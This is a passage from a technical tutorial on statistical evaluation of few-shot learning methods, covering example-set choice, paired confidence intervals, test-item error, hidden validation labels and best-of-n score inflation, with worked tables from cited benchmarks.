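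With two objects per class, the order of two weaker methods reversed:

| Method | Published set | Average over 30 random sets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning the whole detector | 20.3 | 15.6 |
| FSRW | 15.5 | 23.6 |

Each average is uncertain by at most about two points, so FSRW's eight-point lead across the random sets is secure. It is less clear whether the choice of set caused the whole reversal. FSRW's score on the published set comes from its developers' paper, while Wang and colleagues obtained its average across the random sets by running the released code. A difference between the published run and the released code could account for part of the change.

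These experiments suggest that a method with a large lead on one shared set is usually the better method, but the size of the lead can be badly wrong. Small leads and the order of methods in the middle of a table are not very reliable. The three-set comparison between PET and GPT-3 is consistent with this, since the gap in its reversal was only two or three points.

### Shared examples under different procedures

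Experiments that give two methods the same examples can still differ in other ways. In *FewNLU*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) retested several methods with published results on FewGLUE. Two of them were ADAPET, a successor to PET that needs no unlabelled data, and P-tuning, which learns part of its prompt as a list of numbers. In the original experiments, ADAPET's developers used fixed settings, while P-tuning's developers chose theirs using a small labelled development set.

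Zheng and colleagues used the same procedure for both. They took 64 labelled items per task, split them at random into 32 for training and 32 for choosing settings, and averaged the test results over four such splits. RTE is the implication task described earlier. WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and COPA asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

| Task | ADAPET, original | P-tuning, original | ADAPET, retested | P-tuning, retested |
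|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RTE | 76.5 | 76.5 | 74.3 | 63.3 |
| WiC | 54.4 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 55.5 |
| COPA | 89.0 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 85.3 |

The winner changed on WiC and COPA, and a tie on RTE became an 11-point lead for ADAPET. Only the RTE result is clear. On COPA, scores varied by three to four points between splits, about as much as the gap between the methods. COPA's development set also has only 100 questions, so the original two-point lead amounted to two answers.

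Zheng and colleagues attribute the changes to the older procedures, which were less reliable and differed from paper to paper. This is plausible, but their experiment can't establish it because the training examples changed along with the procedure. A cleaner test would have kept the original 32 examples and changed only how each method's settings were chosen.

### Fixed examples in language-model tests

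Fixed example sets are also common in tests of prompted language models. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, comes with five solved questions for each of its 57 subjects, and most evaluators put these five in the prompt. According to *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), this has made MMLU results more reproducible than those of many other tests. Practice on other tests varied widely. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, one public leaderboard used ten sampled examples and the HELM benchmark used none.

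Gu and colleagues therefore wrote a standard for ten multiple-choice tests. For each test they chose five training questions by hand, checked their quality and balanced the correct answers, so that a prompt would not have four As and one B. They used five because longer prompts take more computation and earlier analyses had found that adding more examples helped little. Anyone can download the exact prompts.

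The standard also fixes the format of the questions, and for good reason. ARC-Challenge is a test of school science, and two sources had reported "25-shot" results on it for the same pair of models:

| Model | Leaderboard, 25 examples | Developer's report, 25 examples | OLMES, 5 examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

The models score about the same on the leaderboard, but Llama 3 leads by 11 points in the developer's report. The main known difference is the format. The leaderboard measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each answer separately. The developer listed the answers in the prompt and had the model choose a letter, which stronger models do much better. An evaluator who used the leaderboard's 25 examples with the developer's format would still get scores that can't be compared with the leaderboard's.

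OLMES uses hand-picked examples, so its scores measure how well a model performs with good examples. Gu and colleagues report that these scores change little under small changes to the wording or the choice of examples, as long as the changes follow their guidelines. They expect larger differences with randomly sampled examples, which may have unbalanced answers or contain errors. OLMES scores are a sensible basis for comparing models, but they don't estimate μ, the average over random draws, and they give little indication of how well a model would perform for someone with few, untidy labels.

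Evaluation toolkits make it easy to reuse an example set, but they don't guarantee that every model gets the same one. In lm-evaluation-harness, a user who takes the first *n* examples of a dataset gives every model the same examples if the dataset has not changed. A user who samples at random also needs the same seed and sampling code. OLMES was designed for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and rely on examples to show them the task. Stronger models often gain little from examples, so some evaluators now omit the examples.

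When current models are given examples, the choice of examples can still change a study's main result. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a test in which models saw four labelled portraits, two real and two generated, and then judged about 200 others. The researchers compared one fixed set of four with five new draws. Across the five draws, GPT-5.5 scored between 72.3 and 89.0 percent, which ranges from about 13 points below the human average of 85.2 to about four points above it. GPT-5.4 ranged from 64.0 to 82.2 percent, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 84.5 on one draw, just below the human average. These ranges somewhat overstate the effect of the examples, because each draw also changed a few of the test portraits and the models' answers vary from run to run.

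### What to publish with an example set

A paper that states only its seed has not published its example set, because the same seed selects different items under different code. For example, with seed 42 and 100 items numbered from 0, Python's built-in sampling function picks items 81, 14 and 3. Shuffling the same items with the older random generator in NumPy, a common numerical library, puts items 83, 53 and 70 first.

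Gu and colleagues cut long tests down to 1,000 questions and print the line of code they used, `Random(1234).sample(all_instances, 1000)`, which specifies the seed, the generator, the function and the number of items. The code selects the same questions only if the dataset is in the same order. If a new release of the dataset drops the first item, every later item moves up one place and the code returns different questions without an error message.

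The safest course is to publish the examples themselves, as Schick and Schütze did. Where privacy or a licence forbids that, as with many medical scans, researchers can publish the examples' identifiers so that anyone with access to the data can rebuild the set. They also need to state the exact version of the dataset. A checksum, a short code computed from the text or image files, lets another researcher confirm that the rebuilt set is identical.

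A record for a small film-review set might look like this (the identifiers and checksum are invented):

```
name:            film-reviews-2shot-07
dataset:         SST-2, release 1.0, training split
identifiers:     row numbers in the original file, from 0
shots:           2 per class, 4 in total
examples:        1841, 6022, 377, 5190  (in prompt order)
labels:          positive, negative, negative, positive
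validation:      912, 4405, 2716, 58
unlabelled data: none
test items:      all 872 sentences of the development split
sampling:        random within each class, no repeats
checksum:        9b1c47e0
```

The order matters for prompted models. For fine-tuned models the training seed usually determines the order, and a record should say so.

The record should include the validation items because they are labels too. Otherwise, one team might train on all four examples with fixed settings while another uses four more labelled reviews to choose a learning rate, and both would report a two-shot result on the same set. The comparison between ADAPET and P-tuning had this weakness. The record should also include unlabelled data, since a method with 20,000 extra reviews has an advantage that isn't reflected in the number of shots.

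If researchers publish several sets, the record should explain how they are related. Mueller and colleagues included each smaller set in the next larger one, so their two-shot scores differ from their one-shot scores only because of the added examples. However, an unrepresentative first example also stays in every larger set. Kang and colleagues balanced how often each image appears across their 20 shared sets. Such sets cover the pool more evenly than independent random draws would, and readers need to know this to calculate a margin of error.

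## Comparing methods over many example sets

When two methods are compared on a single shared example set, the worse one can easily score higher because the set happens to favour it. Running both methods on many shared sets averages out this luck and shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of set. The difference between the two scores is calculated for each set, and the average of these differences is reported with an interval that reflects how much they vary.

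### The paired interval

Here is an invented comparison on five shared draws.

| Draw | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 74 | 71 | 3 |
| 2 | 81 | 80 | 1 |
| 3 | 68 | 67 | 1 |
| 4 | 77 | 73 | 4 |
| 5 | 70 | 69 | 1 |
| **Average** | **74** | **72** | **2** |

If the differences on *J* draws have mean Δ̄ and standard deviation *s*, the 95 percent interval for A's true average lead is

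$$\bar{\Delta}\pm t_{J-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{J}}$$

The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t distribution. It is 4.30 for three draws, 2.78 for five and 2.09 for 20, and is larger for fewer draws because *s* is then less certain too. In the example *s* is 1.4, so the interval is 2 ± 1.8 points, or 0.2 to 3.8. A's lead is small but consistent. Ignoring the pairing would give 2 ± 7.5 points from the same ten scores, an interval too wide to show which method is better.

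The same formula helps with planning. Suppose, as in the previous section, that each method's scores have a spread of 5 points between draws and that the two methods' scores correlate at 0.8. The differences then have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The table shows how far the interval would extend on either side of the average lead.

| Draws per method | Shared draws, paired | Separate draws |
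|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 7.9 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Five shared draws give a better comparison than ten separate ones. Three draws are close to useless, though published work often uses that many. If A's true lead were 2 points, a paired interval from five draws would exclude zero only about one time in five, while an interval from 20 draws would exclude it about three times in four.

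Pairing makes the interval slightly wider when the two methods' scores are uncorrelated. With five draws, the paired interval would be ±8.8 points and the unpaired one ±7.3. With 20 draws, the two would be almost the same width.

The formula also assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, which they won't if a method sometimes fails outright. If A fails outright on one draw in 20, five draws will include no such failure 77 percent of the time, and the interval will then be narrow and centred too high.

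### Why overlapping intervals do not mean a tie

Two methods are not necessarily equivalent when their separate intervals overlap, although many papers treat them as if they were. In the five-draw example, A's interval runs from 67.5 to 80.5 and B's from 65.8 to 78.2. These intervals mostly overlap, yet the paired interval for the difference excludes zero. The separate intervals are wider because they include variation in the difficulty of the draws, which affects both methods and cancels in the difference.

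If each method's interval extends *h* points either side of its average, the two intervals overlap unless the lead exceeds 2*h*. The interval for the difference extends only about 1.4*h* either side with separate draws, and 0.63*h* with shared draws and a correlation of 0.8. In the shared case, a lead between 0.63*h* and 2*h* is therefore good evidence of a real difference, even though the two methods' intervals overlap. Intervals that do not overlap also indicate a difference.

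A paired interval that includes zero doesn't show that two methods perform equally well. An interval from −8 to 8, for example, means that the experiment was too small to tell. To argue that the methods are equivalent, a researcher has to name the smallest difference that would matter and show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero.

### Error from the test items

More draws reduce the error from the choice of examples, but they do nothing about the error from a fixed, finite test set. If A happens to suit the 872 film-review test sentences better than it suits film reviews in general, it will keep that advantage on every draw. With *J* draws and *n* test items, the variance of the average lead is

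$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{\Delta})=\frac{\sigma_E^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{ET}^2}{Jn}$$

Here σ<sub>*E*</sub> measures how much the lead varies between example sets. Each test item also has a gap between how often the two methods get it right over many draws, and σ<sub>*T*</sub> measures how much that gap varies between items. The last term covers variation specific to particular combinations of example set and item. An interval based on the per-draw differences accounts for the first and last terms but not for σ<sub>*T*</sub>.

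Suppose σ<sub>*T*</sub> is 20 points. On 872 items, the margin of ±1.5 points from 20 shared draws grows to about ±2.0 when the test items are also treated as random. With 1,000 draws, it would still be ±1.3. On a test of 56 items, such as CB's development set, no number of draws could bring it below ±5.2.

To estimate the middle term, a researcher can average each method's results on each item over the draws, subtract B's success rate from A's for each item, and divide the variance of these gaps by *n*. The estimate is slightly too large because the gaps still contain some noise from the draws. The term is needed only if the claim is about film reviews in general rather than this test set.

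Zero-shot benchmarks give a model no labelled examples, so there are no draws of examples to account for, but a different prompt could still change the scores. In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models zero-shot on footage from fixed cameras, and they acknowledge that their intervals cover only the sampling of test items.

### Dividing a computing budget

A researcher with limited computing time has to choose between more draws and more test items per draw. Bragg and colleagues simulated this choice when they designed FLEX, which scores methods over many episodes. Training their model on one episode took about 97 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU), and each test item took roughly a tenth of a second. One extra episode therefore took about as long as 1,000 extra test items.

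They gave a simulated model a known average accuracy, let its accuracy vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 5 points, and generated right and wrong answers. They calculated a 95 percent interval from these answers and checked whether it contained the known accuracy. They repeated this 1,000 times for each way of dividing each budget.

The intervals' coverage was within one percentage point of the nominal 95 percent only with more than 60 episodes. Each compute budget had a best split between the number of episodes and the number of test items. The smallest budget whose best split used more than 60 episodes was 36 GPU-hours for the whole benchmark. Raising it to 48 GPU-hours narrowed the intervals by 13 percent, and the next three increases narrowed them by a further 9, 7 and 5 percent. Bragg and colleagues chose 48 GPU-hours, which allowed 90 episodes per dataset with about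 470 test items each.

The threshold of 60 episodes depends on calculating the interval with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed scores to see how much their average moves. With few scores, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. From five episodes, a nominal 95 percent interval would contain the true average only about five times in six. The t formula corrects for this, so five draws can give a valid interval, though a wide one.

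The exact division matters less than it may seem. If training on an episode costs as much as *c* test items, and single answers have variance *v*, the best number of test items per episode is about

$$n^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{c\,v}{\sigma^2}}$$

where σ is the spread between episodes. At 70 percent accuracy *v* is 2,100, so with *c* = 1,000 and σ = 5 the formula gives 290 items. Using 470 instead would widen the interval by only about 2 percent. The assumed spread was probably too low, however. When Bragg and colleagues ran their own model on FLEX, its scores varied by about 8 points on average, which favours more episodes with fewer test items in each.

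The simulation treats every episode's test items as new, but real episodes share them. For example, all 90 TREC episodes draw their examples and test items from the same 500 questions.

### Resampled tasks and new data

Lafargue and colleagues measured how much this sharing matters in image recognition. The usual evaluation has 600 episodes, which they call tasks, of 100 images each, or 60,000 images in total. The test split of DTD, a collection of texture photographs, has only 840 images, so each one appears about 71 times on average.

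The usual interval is calculated as if the 600 tasks were independent evidence. It describes how far the average would move if the sampler drew another 600 tasks from the same 840 images, but not how far it would move with 840 different images. Drawing more tasks from the same images can make the interval as narrow as we like.

For that purpose, Lafargue and colleagues sampled without replacement, so no image appeared in more than one task, and stopped when too few images remained for another. This makes the tasks close to independent, but the DTD dataset yields at most eight. The table gives accuracies and 95 percent intervals for one method, logistic regression on features from the pretrained model CLIP.

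| Dataset | Images | With reuse, 600 tasks | Without reuse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | 79.6 ± 0.5 | 84.0 ± 4.5 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.8 ± 0.9 | 69.9 ± 5.6 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | 70.9 ± 0.9 | 74.8 ± 1.9 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 83.0 ± 0.9 | 77.0 ± 0.9 |
| MSCOCO (common objects) | 151,545 | 72.3 ± 0.8 | 68.0 ± 0.6 |
| Quickdraw (drawings) | 7,710,295 | 75.8 ± 0.7 | 75.5 ± 0.4 |

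On the smallest dataset, the interval without reuse is almost nine times as wide. On the two largest it is narrower, because the sampler can build far more than 600 tasks before it runs out of images. Over all the methods and datasets in the printed results, intervals without reuse are about four times as wide on average. (The paper's text gives a factor of 3.8, but has the two kinds of interval the wrong way round.)

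The same reservation applies to repeated draws from a pool. Twenty sets of 32 film-review sentences use at most 640 of the 6,920 in the pool, so they hardly overlap. But 20 sets with 16 scans per class, from a pool with 100 scans of each class, use each scan about three times on average. The interval calculated from those 20 sets describes new draws from the same pool more than newly collected scans.

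### What pairing can and cannot change

Pairing recovers much of the precision that sampling without reuse loses. On Traffic Signs, Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods' accuracies across tasks. If the methods are equally variable, pairing then narrows the interval for the difference by 43 percent, as much as tripling the number of tasks would. They compared methods 135 times across nine datasets. Separate intervals without reuse gave a clear winner in 57 comparisons, and paired tests on the same tasks did so in 94.

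They also report that the ranking of two methods reversed on Traffic Signs. With the usual procedure, fine-tuning the pretrained model DINO did significantly better than a nearest-average classifier on CLIP features. With paired tests and no reuse of images, it did significantly worse. Pairing alone could not have caused this. It can turn an unclear result into a clear one, but it cannot change which method is ahead, because the average of the differences always equals the difference between the averages.

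The reversal must therefore come from the change of sampler, which may matter because it changes the mixture of classes tested. Without reuse, a class drops out once it has fewer than 20 images left, so later tasks contain only the larger classes. Lafargue and colleagues suggest instead that the dataset happens to favour one method, while the other does better on the wider population of images. That is less likely, because both procedures use the same dataset. The average on Traffic Signs also fell by six points when the sampler changed, far more than either interval allows. Two samplers can define two different values of μ, so a paper has to say which one it estimates.

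### How many test images per task

When no image can appear twice, test images compete with tasks. With 15 test images per class, a five-way, five-shot task uses 100 images. With five, it uses 50, and the same dataset supplies twice as many tasks. Each task then gives a noisier score, so the best choice lies somewhere between. Lafargue and colleagues derive the variance of the average accuracy as

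$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{A})=\frac{K}{NC}\left(\alpha Q+\frac{\beta}{Q}+\gamma\right)$$

for *C* classes of *N* images each, with *K* classes and *Q* test images per class in a task. The constants α, β and γ depend on the method and the number of shots. If α is positive, the minimum is at *Q* = √(β/α), which does not depend on the size of the dataset.

The constants are hard to estimate, so they found the best values by experiment. These were about one test image per class with one shot, five with five shots and seven with ten shots, all well below the customary 15. In simulations with two bell curves, a single large task worked best from about 20 shots upwards. The better task sizes made only a small practical difference, with paired tests settling 97 of the 135 comparisons instead of 94.

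This advice differs from FLEX, which uses hundreds of test items per episode, because the two studies had different constraints. Lafargue and colleagues had few images, and most of their methods took little compute to run, so they wanted as many tasks as the images allowed. Bragg and colleagues had to run training for every episode, while additional test items took very little compute.

### FewTrans: 600 identical tasks on ten datasets

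Luo and colleagues' benchmark, FewTrans, uses shared draws on a large scale, with 600 tasks on each of ten image datasets, which include sketches, satellite photographs and plant diseases. On nine of the ten, a task has between two and 15 classes. No class has more than ten labelled images, and the number varies from class to class. A fixed seed gives every method the same tasks in the same order and the same training batches. Each score combines predictions from several hyperparameter settings, a procedure the next section examines.

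One comparison tested methods that adapt CLIP's image encoder. Training only a new output layer gave an average accuracy of 77.2 percent, and fine-tuning every parameter gave 81.0. Seven more elaborate methods, most of which train only a few parameters, scored between 81.2 and 82.3. Luo and colleagues describe full fine-tuning and these seven methods as very similar, because their intervals of about ±1.0 overlap.

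That conclusion is too strong, both because the methods shared their tasks and because the ±1.0 is the average of the ten datasets' separate intervals. An interval for the ten-dataset average would be only about ±0.3, since errors on different datasets partly cancel. The best method's 1.3-point lead over plain fine-tuning is therefore probably real for these datasets, though it is small compared with the 16-point gap between the weakest and strongest pretrained models in the benchmark.

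Plain fine-tuning also outperformed six specialised methods when CLIP's text encoder was available. Fine-tuning both encoders gave 82.7 percent, and fine-tuning the text encoder alone gave 83.8, while the specialised methods scored between 80.1 and 81.5. Luo and colleagues also tested the adapted models on classes for which they had no labelled examples. Unadapted CLIP scored 69.3 percent on these classes. All six specialised methods scored lower than that, and all three versions of fine-tuning scored higher.

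### Reading the paired tests in full

Luo and colleagues ran paired tests only between full fine-tuning and LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small additions to them. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good on average. Cohen's *d* is the average difference between the methods divided by the standard deviation of that difference across tasks.

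| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA's lead | *p* | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 | 82.21 | 84.45 | 2.24 | 0.0003 | 0.55 |
| EuroSAT | 69.15 | 70.96 | 1.81 | 0.0092 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 85.49 | 87.17 | 1.68 | 0.0004 | 0.54 |
| Textures | 68.69 | 69.76 | 1.07 | 0.0562 | 0.28 |
| Flowers | 96.21 | 97.20 | 0.99 | 0.0012 | 0.49 |
| Quick Draw | 72.45 | 73.23 | 0.78 | 0.1794 | 0.19 |
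| Aircraft | 63.39 | 63.81 | 0.42 | 0.4859 | 0.10 |
| UCF101 | 91.07 | 91.31 | 0.24 | 0.5182 | 0.09 |
| Fungi | 55.73 | 55.84 | 0.11 | 0.8646 | 0.02 |
| Plant Disease | 83.71 | 82.88 | −0.83 | 0.1102 | −0.23 |
| **Overall** | **76.81** | **77.66** | **0.85** | **9 × 10<sup>−7</sup>** | **0.22** |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the practical difference is minimal, citing the small overall effect size and the lack of a significant difference on six of the ten datasets. But LoRA is ahead on nine datasets, and the figures do not fit the stated 600 tasks per dataset. In a paired test, the test statistic equals *d* times the square root of the number of tasks. With 600 tasks, the statistic for CIFAR-100 would be 13.5 and the *p*-value below 10<sup>−30</sup>. The printed *p*-value of 0.0003 fits about 50 tasks, as do the *p*-values in the other rows.

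Six datasets showed no significant difference. If the same average differences and spreads held over 600 tasks, every dataset except Fungi would show one. The paired test's scores also differ from those in the main comparison, where full fine-tuning reached 87.6 percent on EuroSAT, so the test evidently used a different set-up.

*d* measures the lead relative to how much it varies between tasks, so a small value doesn't show whether the lead is worth having. The value here implies that LoRA wins on about 59 percent of tasks. The lead is 0.85 points, with an interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.2 if there were 500 tasks in all. That means LoRA makes about 4 percent fewer errors, and in Luo and colleagues' timings it also takes less than half as long to run.

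### Testing across datasets

The overall *p*-value in the table pools all the tasks, so it supports a claim about these ten datasets. A claim that LoRA tends to do better on datasets of this kind needs a test that treats each dataset as one observation, for the same reason that nested training runs do not count as separate draws.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a common choice. It takes the average difference on each dataset, ranks these differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks separately for each method's wins. In the LoRA comparison, full fine-tuning wins on only one dataset, which has the fifth-smallest difference, so the rank sums are 5 and 50. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, rank sums at least this uneven would occur 2 percent of the time. This result still favours LoRA, but it is far weaker evidence than a probability of 9 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.

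This test has little power with few datasets. With five, the *p*-value cannot fall below 0.0625 even if one method wins on all of them, so a result below 0.05 requires at least six. The test also assumes the datasets are a random sample, which benchmark collections never are.

A paper that runs many tests will find some significant differences by luck. Holm's correction reduces this risk by sorting the *p*-values and comparing the smallest of *k* with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. When it is applied to the ten datasets in the LoRA comparison, the differences on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Flowers remain significant, but the difference on EuroSAT does not.

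Kang and colleagues used both procedures to compare PARA with five other methods across 11 medical datasets. PARA significantly outperformed four of them in both accuracy and F1. It significantly outperformed the fifth, BiomedCoOp, only in F1. BiomedCoOp was also the closest to PARA in average accuracy. PARA had the lowest error of the six methods on eight of the 11 datasets, which a single average would not have shown.

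### Averages and bad draws

In Kang and colleagues' one-shot results, BiomedCoOp beats Tip-Adapter on average but does worse over the worst fifth of draws.

| Method | 1 shot, mean | 1 shot, worst fifth | 4 shots, mean | 4 shots, worst fifth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BiomedCLIP, no examples | 54.4 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| Tip-Adapter | 55.1 | 54.3 | 57.2 | 55.6 |
| BiomedCoOp | 56.9 | 49.1 | 65.2 | 60.1 |
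| PARA | 58.7 | 53.8 | 66.1 | 60.4 |
| CLAP | 47.7 | 34.3 | 61.2 | 53.7 |

With one labelled image per class, none of the 13 adapted methods matches the unadapted model over its worst fifth of draws. A clinic that had to avoid a bad result would do better to use the unadapted model. The conflict between the two measures soon disappears with more labels. With two labelled images per class, BiomedCoOp is level with Tip-Adapter in the worst fifth, and with four it is well ahead.

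The worst fifth of 20 draws is only four scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of those four is about one and a half times as uncertain as the mean of all 20. The four worst draws may also differ between methods, so there are no per-draw differences to average. A bootstrap over whole draws solves this by resampling the draws, keeping both methods' scores for each draw together, and recalculating both worst fifths each time.

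A comparison that uses too few random draws may miss the bad example sets. Three draws include none from the worst fifth of sets about half the time, while 20 draws miss that fifth only about 1 percent of the time. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed the same problem in a related field, where a model learns groups of classes in sequence and its accuracy depends on their order. They tested every order in a case with only 90 possibilities. The best and worst orders differed by as much as 20 points, and the usual three random orders missed these extremes.

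They also argue that three random orders overestimate the mean and underestimate the spread. The first claim cannot hold in general, because the mean of a random sample is correct on average. The underestimated spread is partly due to their formula for the standard deviation, which divides by three instead of two and gives a result about 28 percent too small on average for normally distributed scores. They propose running one order they expect to be easy, one they expect to be hard and one random order. This explores the range well, but the average of hand-picked extremes does not estimate μ, so such results belong in a separate column.

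Papers also need to define "±". Kang and colleagues report 56.89 ± 5.12 for BiomedCoOp with one shot, where 5.12 is the spread between draws. Luo and colleagues use the sign for a 95 percent interval for the mean. A spread of 5.12 over 20 draws would give an interval of only ±2.4 on a single dataset.

### A model results table

The invented results below compare a new method with a baseline on the same 20 draws of 16 examples per class. Each score averages three training runs. For each method, we report the mean score, the spread between draws and the average over its worst fifth of draws.

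| Dataset (test items) | No examples | Baseline | New method | Average lead (95% interval over draws) | Interval over draws and test items | Draws won |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews (872) | 82.3 | 84.1 / 3.0 / 79.9 | 86.0 / 4.0 / 80.4 | +1.9 (0.8 to 3.0) | 0.2 to 3.6 | 16 of 20 |
| News topics (7,600) | 71.5 | 83.4 / 1.8 / 80.9 | 83.0 / 2.0 / 80.2 | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.3) | −1.2 to 0.4 | 8 of 20 |
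| Question types (500) | 48.0 | 74.0 / 3.5 / 69.8 | 78.5 / 6.0 / 68.4 | +4.5 (2.1 to 6.9) | 1.5 to 7.5 | 16 of 20 |

The new method is better on film reviews, but over the worst fifth of draws, neither method reaches the 82.3 percent that the model scores with no examples. On news topics, any advantage for the new method is probably below half a point. On question types, the new method scores clearly higher on average, but its bad draws are slightly worse than the baseline's. Three datasets are too few for a signed-rank test, so the table supports claims about only these datasets.

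Along with such a table, researchers need to publish every method's score on every draw. Someone who later tests a third method on the same 20 sets cannot calculate a paired interval from means and spreads alone, because the interval also depends on how the methods' scores vary together. Bragg and colleagues recommend releasing individual episode results for this reason, and Lafargue and colleagues publish their task descriptions, seeds and accuracies.

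## Choosing settings and examples without hidden labels

Comparing two methods on the same 20 example sets is still unfair if extra labels were used to choose settings for only one of them. If a researcher uses 872 more labelled film reviews to pick a learning rate, a 16-shot score depends on 904 labels instead of 32. Researchers can also use extra labels to choose the wording of a prompt, the step at which training stops, or which random seed to report.

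Extra labels help because a few dozen can't reliably show which of two settings is better. Suppose one setting is 85 percent accurate and another is 80 percent accurate, and that only the better setting is right on 10 percent of items and only the worse one on 5 percent. If a researcher has 32 validation labels, picks the setting with the higher score and tosses a coin after a tie, they will choose the better setting about 76 percent of the time. With 872 labels, they will almost always choose correctly.

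### Labels that the shot count leaves out

Hidden labels are common in research on adapting CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. According to *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the original Tip-Adapter tunes two of its settings on the test set. Even a "zero-shot" score can depend on labels. Perez and colleagues noticed in CLIP's published code that its developers had tuned their prompts and class names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million labelled images. The developers reported that tuning the prompts gave a 5 percent gain.

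The gain can be much larger when a method uses the test labels to choose a setting separately for each test item. The method in *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* has a temperature setting that controls how far the most similar labelled rows outweigh the others. With four labelled rows and two classes, a temperature predicted without the test labels gave 53 percent balanced accuracy, barely better than guessing. An "oracle" that chose the temperature for each test row using its true label reached 77 percent. The paper rightly presents this as an upper bound that may be unachievable, because the oracle can get a row right whenever any candidate temperature gives the correct answer.

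Choosing settings by test accuracy distorts a ranking more when only some methods benefit from it. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models, using eight architectures on each of five datasets. For every architecture, they tried 30 settings and picked one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. When only one model used the test set, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. When all of them used it, only two did, and both had been almost tied with the model they passed.

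That result is less reassuring for few-shot work. The datasets had thousands of labelled items, so choosing settings without the test set already worked well, and tuning on the test set added only about 1.8 points on RTE and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. With 32 labels, choosing settings without the test set works much worse, and methods that depend on careful tuning lose more than those that don't. Tuning every method on the test set shows which one would win if good settings were known in advance.

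Some papers give competing methods an advantage and disclose it. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) uses the test set to choose the stopping point for competing methods that need a validation set, and labels those results as upper bounds. The new method relies on its own validation score. Any win for the new method is more convincing because the comparison favours its competitors.

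### The best of ten equally good runs

A researcher can inflate a score without changing the method at all, by running it several times and reporting the best result. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the best of *n* runs is expected to exceed their true average by

$$s\,n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of it below *z*. The table gives this excess for a spread of 5 points. The last column compares the best run with a single run of an equally good rival. All *n* + 1 runs are equally likely to come out on top, so the rival wins only once in *n* + 1 times.

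| Runs | Best run's expected excess | Chance of beating an equal rival |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 75% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 83% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 91% |
| 20 | 9.3 | 95% |
| 50 | 11.2 | 98% |

So the best of ten runs scores about 7.7 points above their average, which is more than most gaps between methods in this field. The same calculation applies whether the runs differ in training seed, example set or prompt wording, provided that *s* is the spread from that source. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) applies it to companies that submit several private versions of a chatbot to a public ranking. The paper's formula, *s*√(2 ln *n*), is an approximation that gives too high a figure for small *n*, such as 10.7 points instead of 7.7 for ten runs.

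Reporting each method's best run favours unstable methods, even when every method gets the same number of runs. With ten runs each, a method with a spread of 1 point gains 1.5 points, and a method with a spread of 5 points gains 7.7. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this effect on nearly 2,000 ordinary datasets using AUC, a score that is usually between 0.5 and 1. Reporting the best of ten seeds added 0.016 to the AUC of random forests, and the best of 100 added 0.026. Logistic regression gained nothing, because it gives the same result under every seed.

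*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) rejects the argument that reporting the best of ten runs is fair because someone using the method in practice could also run it ten times and keep the best result. If the method includes choosing the best of ten runs, those ten runs count as one run of the method, and a fair test has to repeat the whole procedure. In few-shot learning, the user also needs labels to know which result is best. The procedure is legitimate if those labels come from the example set, but nobody outside the laboratory can carry it out if they come from the test set.

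### True few-shot selection

Perez and colleagues proposed names for these situations. *Tuned* few-shot learning uses a large validation set to help choose the prompt, the settings or the design of the method. *Multi-distribution* few-shot learning uses labelled data from other tasks for this purpose. *True* few-shot learning bases every choice on the example set alone. They argue that a tuned method should be compared with ordinary supervised learning on the same total number of labels, since anyone with a large validation set could train on it.

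They then tested two ways of choosing with only the example set. Both divide it into *J* parts, or folds, *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F<sub>J</sub>*. Cross-validation trains on all the folds but one, measures the loss on the one left out, and averages over the folds:

$$\mathrm{CV}(m)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{k=1}^{J} L\left(m \text{ trained on all folds except } F_k;\; F_k\right)$$

Minimum description length, or MDL, trains only on the folds that come earlier:

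$$\mathrm{MDL}(m)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{k=1}^{J} L\left(m \text{ trained on } F_1,\dots,F_{k-1};\; F_k\right)$$

The name comes from data compression. A model that predicts each new label well from the earlier ones needs little extra information to reconstruct them all.

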